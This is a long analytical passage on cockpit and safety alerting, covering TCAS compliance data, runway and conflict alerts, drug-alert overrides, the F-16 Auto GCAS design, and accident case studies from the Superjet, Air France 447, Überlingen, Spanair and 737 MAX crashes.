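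Compliance with terrain warnings is hard to measure from outside the airline. An aircraft's transponder reports collision advisories to air traffic control but not terrain warnings, so researchers need the airline's own flight recordings, which airlines seldom release.

### Airborne collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is mandatory worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one's closest approach. It first gives a traffic alert, telling the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready to respond. If the danger continues, it gives a resolution advisory, usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach. This is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep the present vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their advisories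 so that they don't send both aircraft in the same vertical direction.

TCAS times its resolution advisories for a pilot who responds after 5 seconds with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity (Londner and Moss, 2017, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*). It has no model of the individual pilot, so a crew that takes 9 seconds to respond gets the advisory no sooner than one that takes 3.

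Accident counts can't show how well TCAS works, because three collisions in almost half a century are too few to establish a rate. Airline jets collided with light aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The US requirement for TCAS took full effect at the end of 1993, and the next midair collision involving an airline jet in US airspace, with an Army helicopter near Washington, came in January 2025. The 2025 collision also happened below about 1,000 feet, where TCAS gives no resolution advisories because telling a crew to descend that close to the ground would be unsafe and many alerts would be unneeded. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the bill would require the FAA to evaluate a lower cut-off for ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS.

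The measurements of compliance are much better. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It found 1,256 first advisories, about one for every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. The study assessed compliance in two ways for the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds.

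| Measure | 8 seconds after the advisory | 12 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by fixed targets (Method A) | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Correct, allowing for reaction and acceleration (Method B) | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak (Method B) | 31.4% | 28.4% |

Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed, which is harsh on crews who respond correctly. For example, the crew of an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute may be told to descend at 1,500. They take 5 seconds to react, then accelerate downward at a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the instruction, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet a minute, even though the crew have done exactly what TCAS assumes. Method B counts the change in vertical speed in the crew's favor.

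*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, reports that 34 percent of crews were flying opposite to the advisory at 8 seconds by Method A, but 1 percent by Method B. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses. The airline association IATA planned to give its members Method B figures from 2025.

Even by the more lenient method, nearly half the crews were not fully complying at 12 seconds. For advisories to climb or descend, which require the largest change, correct responses never exceeded 33 percent by either method. TCAS strengthens or reverses its first advisory when that advisory isn't working, and crews responded incorrectly to these changes more than half the time.

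Pilots report higher compliance. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that 15 percent of advisories weren't followed. That is close to the Method B result, in which about 82 percent of crews were at least moving the right way at 12 seconds and 18 percent were not. The gap between the survey and the stricter measure may be smaller than it looks, because pilots may well count a slow or gentle response as following the advisory even though it doesn't meet the TCAS criteria.

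The main reason in the survey was that the crew could see the other aircraft. In the United States, crews may disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51 percent of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated in height by 500 feet, and 12 percent came during approaches to parallel runways. By the definitions used here, these are mostly nuisance alerts. They also cite US compliance of 41 percent for climbs and 59 percent for descents, even under a lenient test that required a vertical speed of 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

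Londner and Moss analyzed about 81,000 US encounters and found five factors that predicted whether pilots responded to an advisory: whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, whether it said climb or descend, whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways, the distance to the other aircraft, and the aircraft's own vertical speed. Some of these are signs that the advisory was unnecessary, but others only make it awkward to follow, so a lack of need alone does not explain why pilots ignore advisories.

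Average compliance rates can hide the resulting danger. Suppose crews follow 80 percent of advisories in one kind of encounter and 20 percent in another, and the two kinds are equally common. Overall compliance is 50 percent. If most of the real collision risk lies in the second kind, a safety study that assumes 50 percent everywhere will greatly overestimate how many collisions the advisories prevent. Londner and Moss used their model in simulations of dangerous encounters and found that standard models of pilot response may underestimate the risk in this way.

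Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical space when the crew responded correctly to an advisory than when they didn't. But radar can't show why a crew failed to respond, and it updates only about every four seconds, which is coarse for judging an 8-second reaction.

In a two-week sample, TCAS was out of service on 1.4 percent of airline flights and set to give traffic alerts but no avoidance advisories on another 0.6 percent. The traffic-alerts-only setting was probably a mistake in most cases, but pilots sometimes select it briefly near parallel runways to avoid advisories about an aircraft they are already watching.

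Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of TCAS advisories in congested airspace and another that uses the autopilot and its guidance display to help crews fly them. The second function moves TCAS some way from recommending an action towards automatic recovery.

### Runways

An overrun alert has to predict where the aircraft will stop. Before touchdown, the more advanced systems use the aircraft's height, speed and position to estimate its touchdown point and braking distance, then compare these with the length of the runway. If the runway is too short, a voice alert warns the crew while they can still go around. After touchdown, the system can call for maximum braking. For the fast, high aircraft in the opening example, such a system would detect that the runway was too short, while a simpler one would report only that the speed or height had passed a limit. The prediction depends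 on the crew entering the right runway condition. If they select "dry" and the runway is wet, the alert may come too late or not at all.

European rules require an overrun alerting system on large airliners that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2025. Older aircraft are exempt, and because airliners fly for decades, many will continue to land without the system.

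The United States has not imposed an equivalent requirement for overruns, and its recent work mostly concerns other runway hazards. Air Freight News' *FAA seeks new technology in response to uptick in close calls* describes the FAA's request for advice on alerts to stop crews landing on or taking off from the wrong runway or a taxiway, which it calls a first step towards a mandate. Recommendations published by the FAA propose that the agency *encourage* airlines to buy collision alerts for existing aircraft. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026) defines "collision prevention technology" as equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and gives the crew audible alerts.

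The main argument for alerting the crew directly is that it saves time. When an alarm sounds in the control tower instead, a controller has to react and then warn the crew over a radio channel that may be busy. In fog at Austin, Texas, in 2023, a FedEx aircraft nearly landed on top of a Southwest jet that was still on the runway. AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes* reports that Honeywell recreated the incident with a Boeing 757 and its Surf-A system, which uses transponder data to announce "traffic on runway". The alert would have given the FedEx crew an extra 28 seconds. However, this is Honeywell's result for one incident, and the benefit depends on when the conflict begins. At LaGuardia in March 2026, a fire truck received clearance to cross only 12 seconds before the aircraft that hit it touched down.

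### Controllers and their conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers also get alerts when the system predicts that two aircraft will pass too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied how controllers respond to these alerts at work. They reconstructed the aircraft tracks around 495 alerts and identified which alerts were true, whether the controller changed an aircraft's path, and when.

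Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that these controllers responded later, as would be expected from a cry-wolf effect. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that 47 percent of 497 alerts at five facilities were false, and that facilities with more false alerts didn't have more losses of separation.

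In the laboratory, by contrast, the student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* complied less as their traffic alerts became more prone to false alarms. The difference is probably that the controllers were already watching the same aircraft on radar and had usually assessed the situation before the alert, while the students were flying a tracking task and needed the alert to know where to look. Often the controllers had changed a flight path before the system reacted.

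This fits the chemical-plant experiments, in which volunteers ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them. It also suggests that the controllers' good record might fail when a conflict is hard to picture from the radar display. In those conflicts, they depended more on the alerting system but complied with it less. Those are the conflicts in which a controller most needs help, and the only ones for which Wickens and colleagues suggested changing the system.

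The study compared a handful of facilities that must have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts, so it could have missed a modest effect. Its false-alert rate was also fairly low for a safety alert. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), experts classified 99.9 percent of the conflict alerts they reviewed as false. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 19 reported a higher workload and 10 a poorer grasp of the traffic. Controllers can apparently keep answering true alerts even when false ones burden them. An earlier human factors report for the FAA, based on records from several kinds of facility, recommended changes to the alerts' algorithms and presentation, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need to alter the algorithms substantially.

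### Drug alerts in hospitals and clinics

Software for prescribing drugs alerts doctors to allergies, interactions and wrong doses, but doctors dismiss most of the alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49 and 96 percent. A high override rate doesn't by itself mean that doctors are careless. Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode 53 percent of them, and reviewers judged about 53 percent of those overrides appropriate, which implies that roughly a quarter of all alerts were wrongly dismissed. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at similar rates, 77 and 78 percent, but 92 percent of the allergy overrides were appropriate,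 compared with only 12 percent of the kidney-function overrides.

### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness and cannot respond to an alert. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

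The system uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to continuously predict the path it would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares this path with a digital terrain map stored on board. The system does nothing until the predicted path is about to touch the ground, then rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

A simplified calculation shows how late this can be. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 820 feet a second, or about 490 knots. It is losing 410 feet of height every second. In a steady pull-up at n times gravity, the flight path curves with a radius of roughly

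R = V² ÷ (g × (n − 1))

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is R × (1 − cos 30°). With n at 5, the radius is about 5,200 feet and the loss is about 700 feet. If the aircraft needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 410. Auto GCAS could therefore wait until about 1,100 feet, which is 2.7 seconds before impact. A warning that allowed the pilot 5 seconds to react would have to sound at about 3,200 feet, where plenty of pilots on a training attack would be diving on purpose.

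Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes one rescue. A student pulled more than 8 g in a turn and blacked out, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor called "Two recover" over the radio, with no effect. Less than four seconds before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the automatic recovery system had done it until they watched the recording.

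### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The designers ranked three requirements for the system. The first was to do no harm, so it must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger, as Boeing's MCAS did in the 737 MAX. The second was not to interfere with low flying, weapons attacks, close formation or air combat. The third was to prevent a collision, but only if the system could do so while meeting the first two.

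Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, set out to explain why avoiding nuisance activations ranked above recovering the aircraft. One practical reason is that pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. If it interrupts them often, they will switch it off, and it can't prevent a collision while it is off.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers tested what would count as a nuisance interruption. Pilots dived towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the engineers found that time to impact worked better, and that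 a single equation for it could serve all aircraft, provided the recovery was aggressive.

The tests showed the latest time at which pilots would still choose to recover, and the aircraft's performance determines the latest time at which recovery is possible. Lyons and colleagues call the interval between these two times the *nuisance budget*. If Auto GCAS acts within that interval, any pilot in control would already have acted, and the aircraft can still recover.

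Waiting this long makes it almost unnecessary to infer what the pilot intends, beyond assuming that the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented in one low dive out of 10,000. Several seconds before the limit, half the pilots who are in full control might still be diving, so a continued dive raises the probability that the pilot is in trouble only to about 1 in 5,000. If just one in a million pilots in full control would still be diving inside the nuisance budget, a continued dive at that point raises the probability to about 99 percent. The difference comes entirely from waiting. The system also doesn't need to distinguish a blackout from disorientation or fixation on a target, because the remedy is the same.

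This method works only when there is a moment by which competent operators would nearly always have acted and after which recovery is still possible. Unstable approaches have no such moment before touchdown, because crews continue nearly all of them.

### The price of waiting

A recovery that begins at the last instant leaves little room for error. If the terrain map is wrong or the aircraft responds more slowly than predicted, the aircraft may already be too low to avoid the ground. Whitcomb and colleagues also count hitting trees and man-made obstacles as ground collisions, and a terrain map may not include these. The designers have accepted that the aircraft may crash whenever the first two priorities conflict with the third.

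The Air Force designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of the ground collisions in its historical records. Service records can't confirm that the system meets this goal, because nobody knows exactly how many crashes would have happened without it.

A pilot who starts an attack too low also gets no help until the last seconds, and may not learn that the plan was poor. The head-up display gives one earlier sign, a pair of arrowheads that move toward each other as the automatic recovery approaches. Pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrowheads made the system easier to anticipate. Lyons and colleagues worry that the arrowheads, by showing how much room is left, might also tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground.

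### Fifteen test pilots

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they did or didn't trust the system. The absence of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in testing, the arrowheads, and the manoeuvre, because they had been trained to do the same wings-level 5 g pull-up. They became much more accepting once they no longer worried about interference.

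These findings support the order of the priorities, but the evidence is weak. Test pilots see a system perform many times under controlled conditions, while an ordinary squadron pilot may never see it act. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much trust would fall if, say, one fly-up in 50 were unnecessary. Mark Skoog was an author of both the study and the design paper.

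Airman Magazine reports that the tests behind the pilots' confidence included 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights, without a failure. The true failure rate under the tested conditions could still be as high as about 1 in 560 (the 95% upper confidence limit), and it could be different under other conditions.

### Counting the saves

Published totals of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ slightly. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier article from the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.

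The figures appear to come from the same running count at different times. Each total adds one aircraft and one pilot to the previous one, and a single rescue of a two-seat F-16 would explain why every total has one more pilot than aircraft. The best current figures are therefore probably the manufacturer's 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, with 11 aircraft and 12 pilots as the official count. The two pages are undated, so a delay in confirming or publishing the latest save could explain the difference.

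Either total already exceeds the 10 lives that the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life. A save is stronger evidence than a fall in accidents, because investigators can examine a recording of the dive. They still have to judge whether the pilot would have recovered unaided, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious seconds from the ground and harder if the pilot was distracted.

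The totals omit unnecessary fly-ups, so they can't show whether the system avoids interfering, as promised. Missing data has been a problem for the programme before. In 2003 the Air Force asked Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review why the programme had stalled, and he found that the accident study used against it "did not have denominators". After adding flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated.

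### Automatic emergency braking

Cars offer a better comparison of warning with acting, because manufacturers have sold the same models with and without each system. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared rates of police-reported crashes in which a car ran into the back of another. A warning alone cut these crashes by 27 percent, and a warning with automatic braking cut them by 50 percent. Buyers who choose a safety option may drive more carefully than those who don't, but that would affect both figures, so braking probably adds a good deal to the warning. Automatic braking can also create a hazard when it stops a car for no reason. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of needless braking, some of which involved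 collisions. Complaints are a poor guide to the true rate, since most drivers who feel one unexplained jolt never report it. Unlike a fighter pilot in a dive, a driver approaching stopped traffic often brakes late on purpose, so the system has much less time to establish that the driver hasn't noticed the danger.

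## Accident investigations

Unlike recordings of Auto GCAS saves, accident investigations deal with flights that ended badly. Investigators match the aircraft's data to the cockpit voice recording, second by second, to establish what the crew did and what they probably believed. None of the investigators of the accidents below set out to determine whether a machine that inferred the crew's beliefs would have done better, so any answer is a judgement rather than a finding.

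### The Sukhoi Superjet: a true warning disbelieved

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta hit a ridge of Mount Salak at about 6,000 feet, killing all 45 people aboard. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the captain was flying a circle to lose height before returning to land.

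During the circle, the captain switched on the terrain display to show it to a potential customer in the cockpit. The aircraft was pointing north-east over flat land, and the captain remarked that there was "no problem with terrain, at this moment". The guest agreed that it was flat, and the conversation moved on to fuel consumption. The captain had to keep selecting new headings to keep the autopilot turning, but he stopped. The aircraft rolled level and flew south out of the circle, towards a mountain that was probably hidden by cloud. Neither pilot seems to have noticed, and five seconds after the turn had ended, the co-pilot was still talking about what he would do once it was complete.

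The first warning came 50 seconds after that remark.

| Seconds after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A voice calls "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2 to 8 | The voice calls "Avoid terrain" six times |
| 3 | The co-pilot asks "What is that?" |
| 10 | The captain switches the terrain warning off and says "may be ... data base" |
| 24 | Last moment at which pilots in a simulator could still avoid the ridge |
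| 31 | A voice calls "Gear not down", and the captain briefly raises the nose |
| 38 | Impact |

NTSC concluded that the captain attributed the warning to an error in the terrain database. He had supervised the warning system's certification tests on this aircraft type and flown nine of the test flights, so he was an unlikely person to dismiss it. Knowing how such a system can fail may have made this wrong explanation come to mind more easily, though that is a guess. The manual allowed pilots who doubted an alert to switch the function off. When he did so, this removed the best evidence against his explanation, the red area marking dangerous ground, from both pilots' displays.

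Nineteen seconds before the first warning, the captain told the co-pilot to request a descent to 1,600 feet, which makes sense only over low ground. He then switched the warning off without climbing. A machine with access to the conversation could have inferred from this, with some confidence, that he thought the land was flat and would reject an alert based on the map.

I think that inference would have been of limited use after the first warning. A captain who doubts the map needs evidence from another source, and the obvious one is the radio altimeter. The "gear not down" alert normally requires a height under 800 feet for more than five seconds, so the altimeter was probably reading less than 800 feet at least 12 seconds before impact. But confirmation had to come at least 14 seconds before impact to be useful. The altimeter could have provided it in time only if the ground had risen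 noticeably some seconds earlier.

The better opportunity to alert the crew came when the co-pilot spoke as if the aircraft were still turning. A system that interpreted his remark correctly could have issued an alert that the turn had ended and that there was high ground ahead. This would have corrected the mistaken belief almost a minute before the warning that the captain disbelieved. However, the system would have had to interpret cockpit conversation well enough to distinguish a remark about the current turn from one about the next, which is a demanding requirement for a safety system.

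An automatic recovery system like Auto GCAS wouldn't have needed any of this information, but it would have had to rely on the map, which the captain suspected was wrong.

### Air France 447: a warning that stopped at the wrong time

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and killed 228 people. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

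The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. Within about five seconds, a stall warning sounded briefly. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. At 11 seconds the other pilot said "we've lost the speeds". The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed.

The stall warning began again at 46 seconds, and this time it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept applying nose-up inputs. The captain came back at about 97 seconds. The warning stopped at almost the same time, although the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

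The warning stopped because the computers are designed to treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and without a valid angle there is no stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it raised the measured speed, made the angle valid again and restarted the warning, so to the pilot it seemed to cause the alarm. BEA found that on at least two occasions he reacted by wrongly raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

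This is the best-known feature of the accident, but correcting the 60-knot rule alone would probably not have saved the flight. BEA considered that by then only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

The cockpit systems gave the crew very little help in the first minute, when they needed it. The flight computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but no message on the display identified the cause. Instead, the pilots saw a series of consequences, along with a maximum speed but no minimum. An alarm for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Then the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilot's main display, reappeared and indicated a climb when the crew needed to descend to recover from the stall.

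It is unclear how the pilots interpreted the stall warning, because neither mentioned it. They may not have heard it (inattentional deafness), or they may have thought it was false. BEA notes that almost all crews who heard the same warning during earlier losses of airspeed data found it surprising and irrelevant. The pilot flying may also have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the long warning, and 51 seconds into it he said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. But in between he used full thrust, which is consistent with responding to a stall.

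I think a machine could have helped in that first minute without determining which of these beliefs he held. The other pilot told him several times to descend, and he agreed, but the aircraft kept climbing. A machine could have detected that mismatch in the same way as a slip. A useful message would have been that the speed readings were wrong, the aircraft was climbing and the nose had to come down. The machine would have needed an estimate of the aircraft's motion that didn't depend on airspeed, which it could have calculated from pitch, thrust and vertical speed.

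Inferring what the pilot believed about his speed would have mattered more later. A pilot who thinks he is too fast needs to be told that he is too slow, and the word "stall" may not make that clear, because the crew's training had covered stalls at both high and low speeds. But the crew might not have heard another spoken message among the existing alarms. Silencing the altitude alarm would have been simpler and might have helped as much.

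### Überlingen: two instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, the collision avoidance system, and both units worked. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) published its final report, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, in 2004.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
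|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller instructs the crew to descend | – |
| 36 | TCAS: "Climb" | TCAS: "Descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 13 | – | Crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | – |

The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend before their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. According to the chart of the last minute in BFU's appendix, a co-pilot then said, "It says 'climb'." Another pilot answered, "He is guiding us down," and the co-pilot asked, "Descend?" The crew continued to descend, while the Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory.

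The Tupolev's crew apparently believed that the controller had better information. They were wrong, but the rules were partly to blame. Aviation Safety Network's list of causes from the investigation includes international and national rules on TCAS that were incomplete and in places contradictory. FlightGlobal quotes BFU's view that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. A crew could know that procedure and still hesitate if their other rules gave priority to the controller.

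Here the crew stated their reasoning aloud, so inferring it would have taken little more than speech recognition. They had two contradictory instructions and had chosen the controller's. They lacked one fact, that TCAS had instructed the other aircraft to descend. The Tupolev's unit had this information because the two units had coordinated their advisories, but it only called "climb". I think "climb, other aircraft descending" would have had a fair chance of changing their minds, because it explained why the controller's instruction was dangerous. About half a minute remained, enough for a longer message. In a more typical encounter, the extra words could take time the crew needed for the manoeuvre.

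Another remedy, which required no conversation, was for the Boeing's TCAS to reverse its advisory from descend to climb once it was clear that the Tupolev was still descending. Instead, it strengthened the original advisory. A later version of TCAS reverses advisories more readily when one crew isn't complying.

Even reversing the Boeing's advisory requires predicting what people will do, because it helps only if the Tupolev's crew keep disobeying theirs. If they start obeying at the same moment, both aircraft climb. The system can make this prediction without the crew's reasons for descending, but it needs a rough human policy to estimate how likely they are to continue.

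### Spanair 5022: the warning that didn't sound

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 with 172 people aboard began its take-off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted. (Slats are movable surfaces on the front of the wing that, like flaps, add lift at low speed.) The take-off warning should have sounded, but The Independent's *Madrid crash jet flaps 'not set for take off'* reports that, according to the preliminary findings, the cockpit recorder picked up no sound from it.

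The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated four seconds after lift-off. SKYbrary's *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* says the crew did not realise that the configuration was the cause. The aircraft never rose above 40 feet. It hit the ground ten seconds after the warning began, and only 18 people survived.

The crew had several chances to catch the lapse. They had returned to the stand earlier because a temperature probe was overheating, and they set off again after about an hour's delay. They then failed to set the flaps, did not compare the flap lever with the indicator lights, and skipped the item in the take-off briefing. According to the official findings reported by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the final visual check "was not a real check" of the flap and slat positions. The pilots presumably believed that the aircraft was ready,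 and the warning did not sound.

The overheating probe may have been a clue that the take-off warning had failed. The probe's heater should operate only in flight. The Spanish final report, CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), describes a relay, R2-5, that helped control both the heater and the warning according to whether the aircraft was on the ground. A fault that left these circuits in their flight setting would have heated the probe and silenced the warning. This explanation is plausible, but the investigators could not reliably establish why the warning failed.

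Modelling this crew's beliefs would have added almost nothing useful, because the designers of the ordinary warning had already assumed that such a crew meant to take off. A better system needed a second way of detecting that the aircraft was on the ground, such as wheel speed. If it had relied on the same faulty signal, it would also have given no warning, however sophisticated its model of the pilots.

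I think making the warning's silence less ambiguous is more promising. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer recommended that airlines test the warning before every flight. Spanair tested it before the first flight of the day but only at some stopovers. A spoken "configuration correct" as the thrust levers go forward would test the system on every take-off, but it would add one more routine message. Crews might stop listening for it, and then they would not notice when it was missing.

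### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: acting on a false reading

In the Superjet and Tupolev accidents, the crew overruled an automated system that was correct. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automated system was wrong and overrode the crew. This system, MCAS, lowered the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high by changing the trim, the setting of the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

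Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair company had miscalibrated an angle-of-attack sensor and that the airline's mechanics missed the fault after installing it. The left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS responded as though the aircraft were about to stall.

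MCAS could move the trim nose-down for up to about nine seconds at a time. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again. On Lion Air 610, it restarted more than 20 times. The captain corrected the trim repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the aircraft dived.

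The pilots could hardly have identified MCAS as the cause, because nobody had told them it existed. A summary of the findings in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) calls MCAS an "undisclosed" system. (KNKT is the Indonesian initials of the committee that also investigated the Superjet.) The crew also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and they apparently treated the problem as unreliable instruments. That was partly correct, but it didn't lead them to the switches that would have disconnected the electric trim.

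Ethiopian 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had published instructions. The sensor failed shortly after lift-off, and MCAS first lowered the nose a little over a minute later. About 35 seconds after that, the crew disconnected the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying fast and they could not move the trim by hand. They seem to have reconnected the electric trim. MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later.

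Each time a pilot trimmed against MCAS, the correction was evidence that MCAS's data was wrong. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a high sensor reading has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, and that pilots oppose the nose-down trim 90 percent of the time if the sensor is faulty and 20 percent of the time if the aircraft really is near a stall. The probability of a fault is then 33 percent after one correction, 69 percent after two, and 91 percent after three. A system that updated this probability after each correction would have stopped trimming long before the twentieth attempt.

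A machine that gives way to a persistent pilot would have done well on Lion Air 610 but disastrously on Air France 447, where the stall was real and the pilot kept raising the nose anyway. The calculation treats each correction as independent evidence, but a pilot who misunderstands the situation will probably repeat the same action for the same reason.

The machine needed better information about the aircraft to tell the two cases apart. The Lion Air jet's second sensor disagreed with the first throughout, while the Air France jet was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, which left little doubt that it had stalled. Boeing's redesign of MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't keep repeating the command. I think comparing the sensors would have helped more than any model of the pilots' beliefs.

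A model of the crew's beliefs might still have improved what they were told. The Lion Air pilots were fighting a nose-down movement without knowing its cause. They needed to know that the automatic trim was lowering the nose and where to find the switches that disconnect it. To choose that information for an alert, a machine would have had to detect that the pilots were countering the movement without addressing its cause, and its designers would have had to admit that the pilots didn't know about MCAS.

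### Flights that leave no report

Investigators study a warning mostly when the flight ends badly. Suppose crews obey 990 of 1,000 true terrain warnings, and the other ten aircraft crash. Investigators will find a disregarded warning in all ten crashes, although crews obeyed 99 percent of the warnings. The same selection hides the disadvantages of possible remedies. A rule that pilots may not switch off a terrain warning in flight seems to have none if the only evidence is the Superjet crash, because crews who correctly switched off a false warning landed safely, and few people outside their airline heard about it.

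Flights that nearly went wrong could fill some of this gap, but the records are often poor. On the flight before Lion Air 610, another crew had similar trouble in the same aircraft and landed safely. According to the summary of KNKT's report, they made an incomplete entry about the defect, and nobody repaired it before the next flight. BEA found that, before the Air France 447 accident, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight paths, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control. They overlooked that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure meant to control it. BEA attributes this oversight partly to vague reports from crews and missing voice recordings.

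Hindsight distorts how investigators judge the accidents they do see. Anyone who reads the Superjet's timeline knows that the mountain is there, and the test pilots whose simulator runs produced the 24-second limit knew it too. Their result, like the simulated returns of US Airways 1549, is better evidence of what the aircraft could do than of what a surprised crew could do.

BEA tried to avoid hindsight bias in judging the Air France captain's decision to rest as the aircraft entered a region of storms. It found the decision understandable given what he knew when he left his seat, though open to question. The crossing seemed normal to him, and most of the airline's other captains rested at the same stage. The decision looks careless now because waiting would have delayed his rest by about fifteen minutes.

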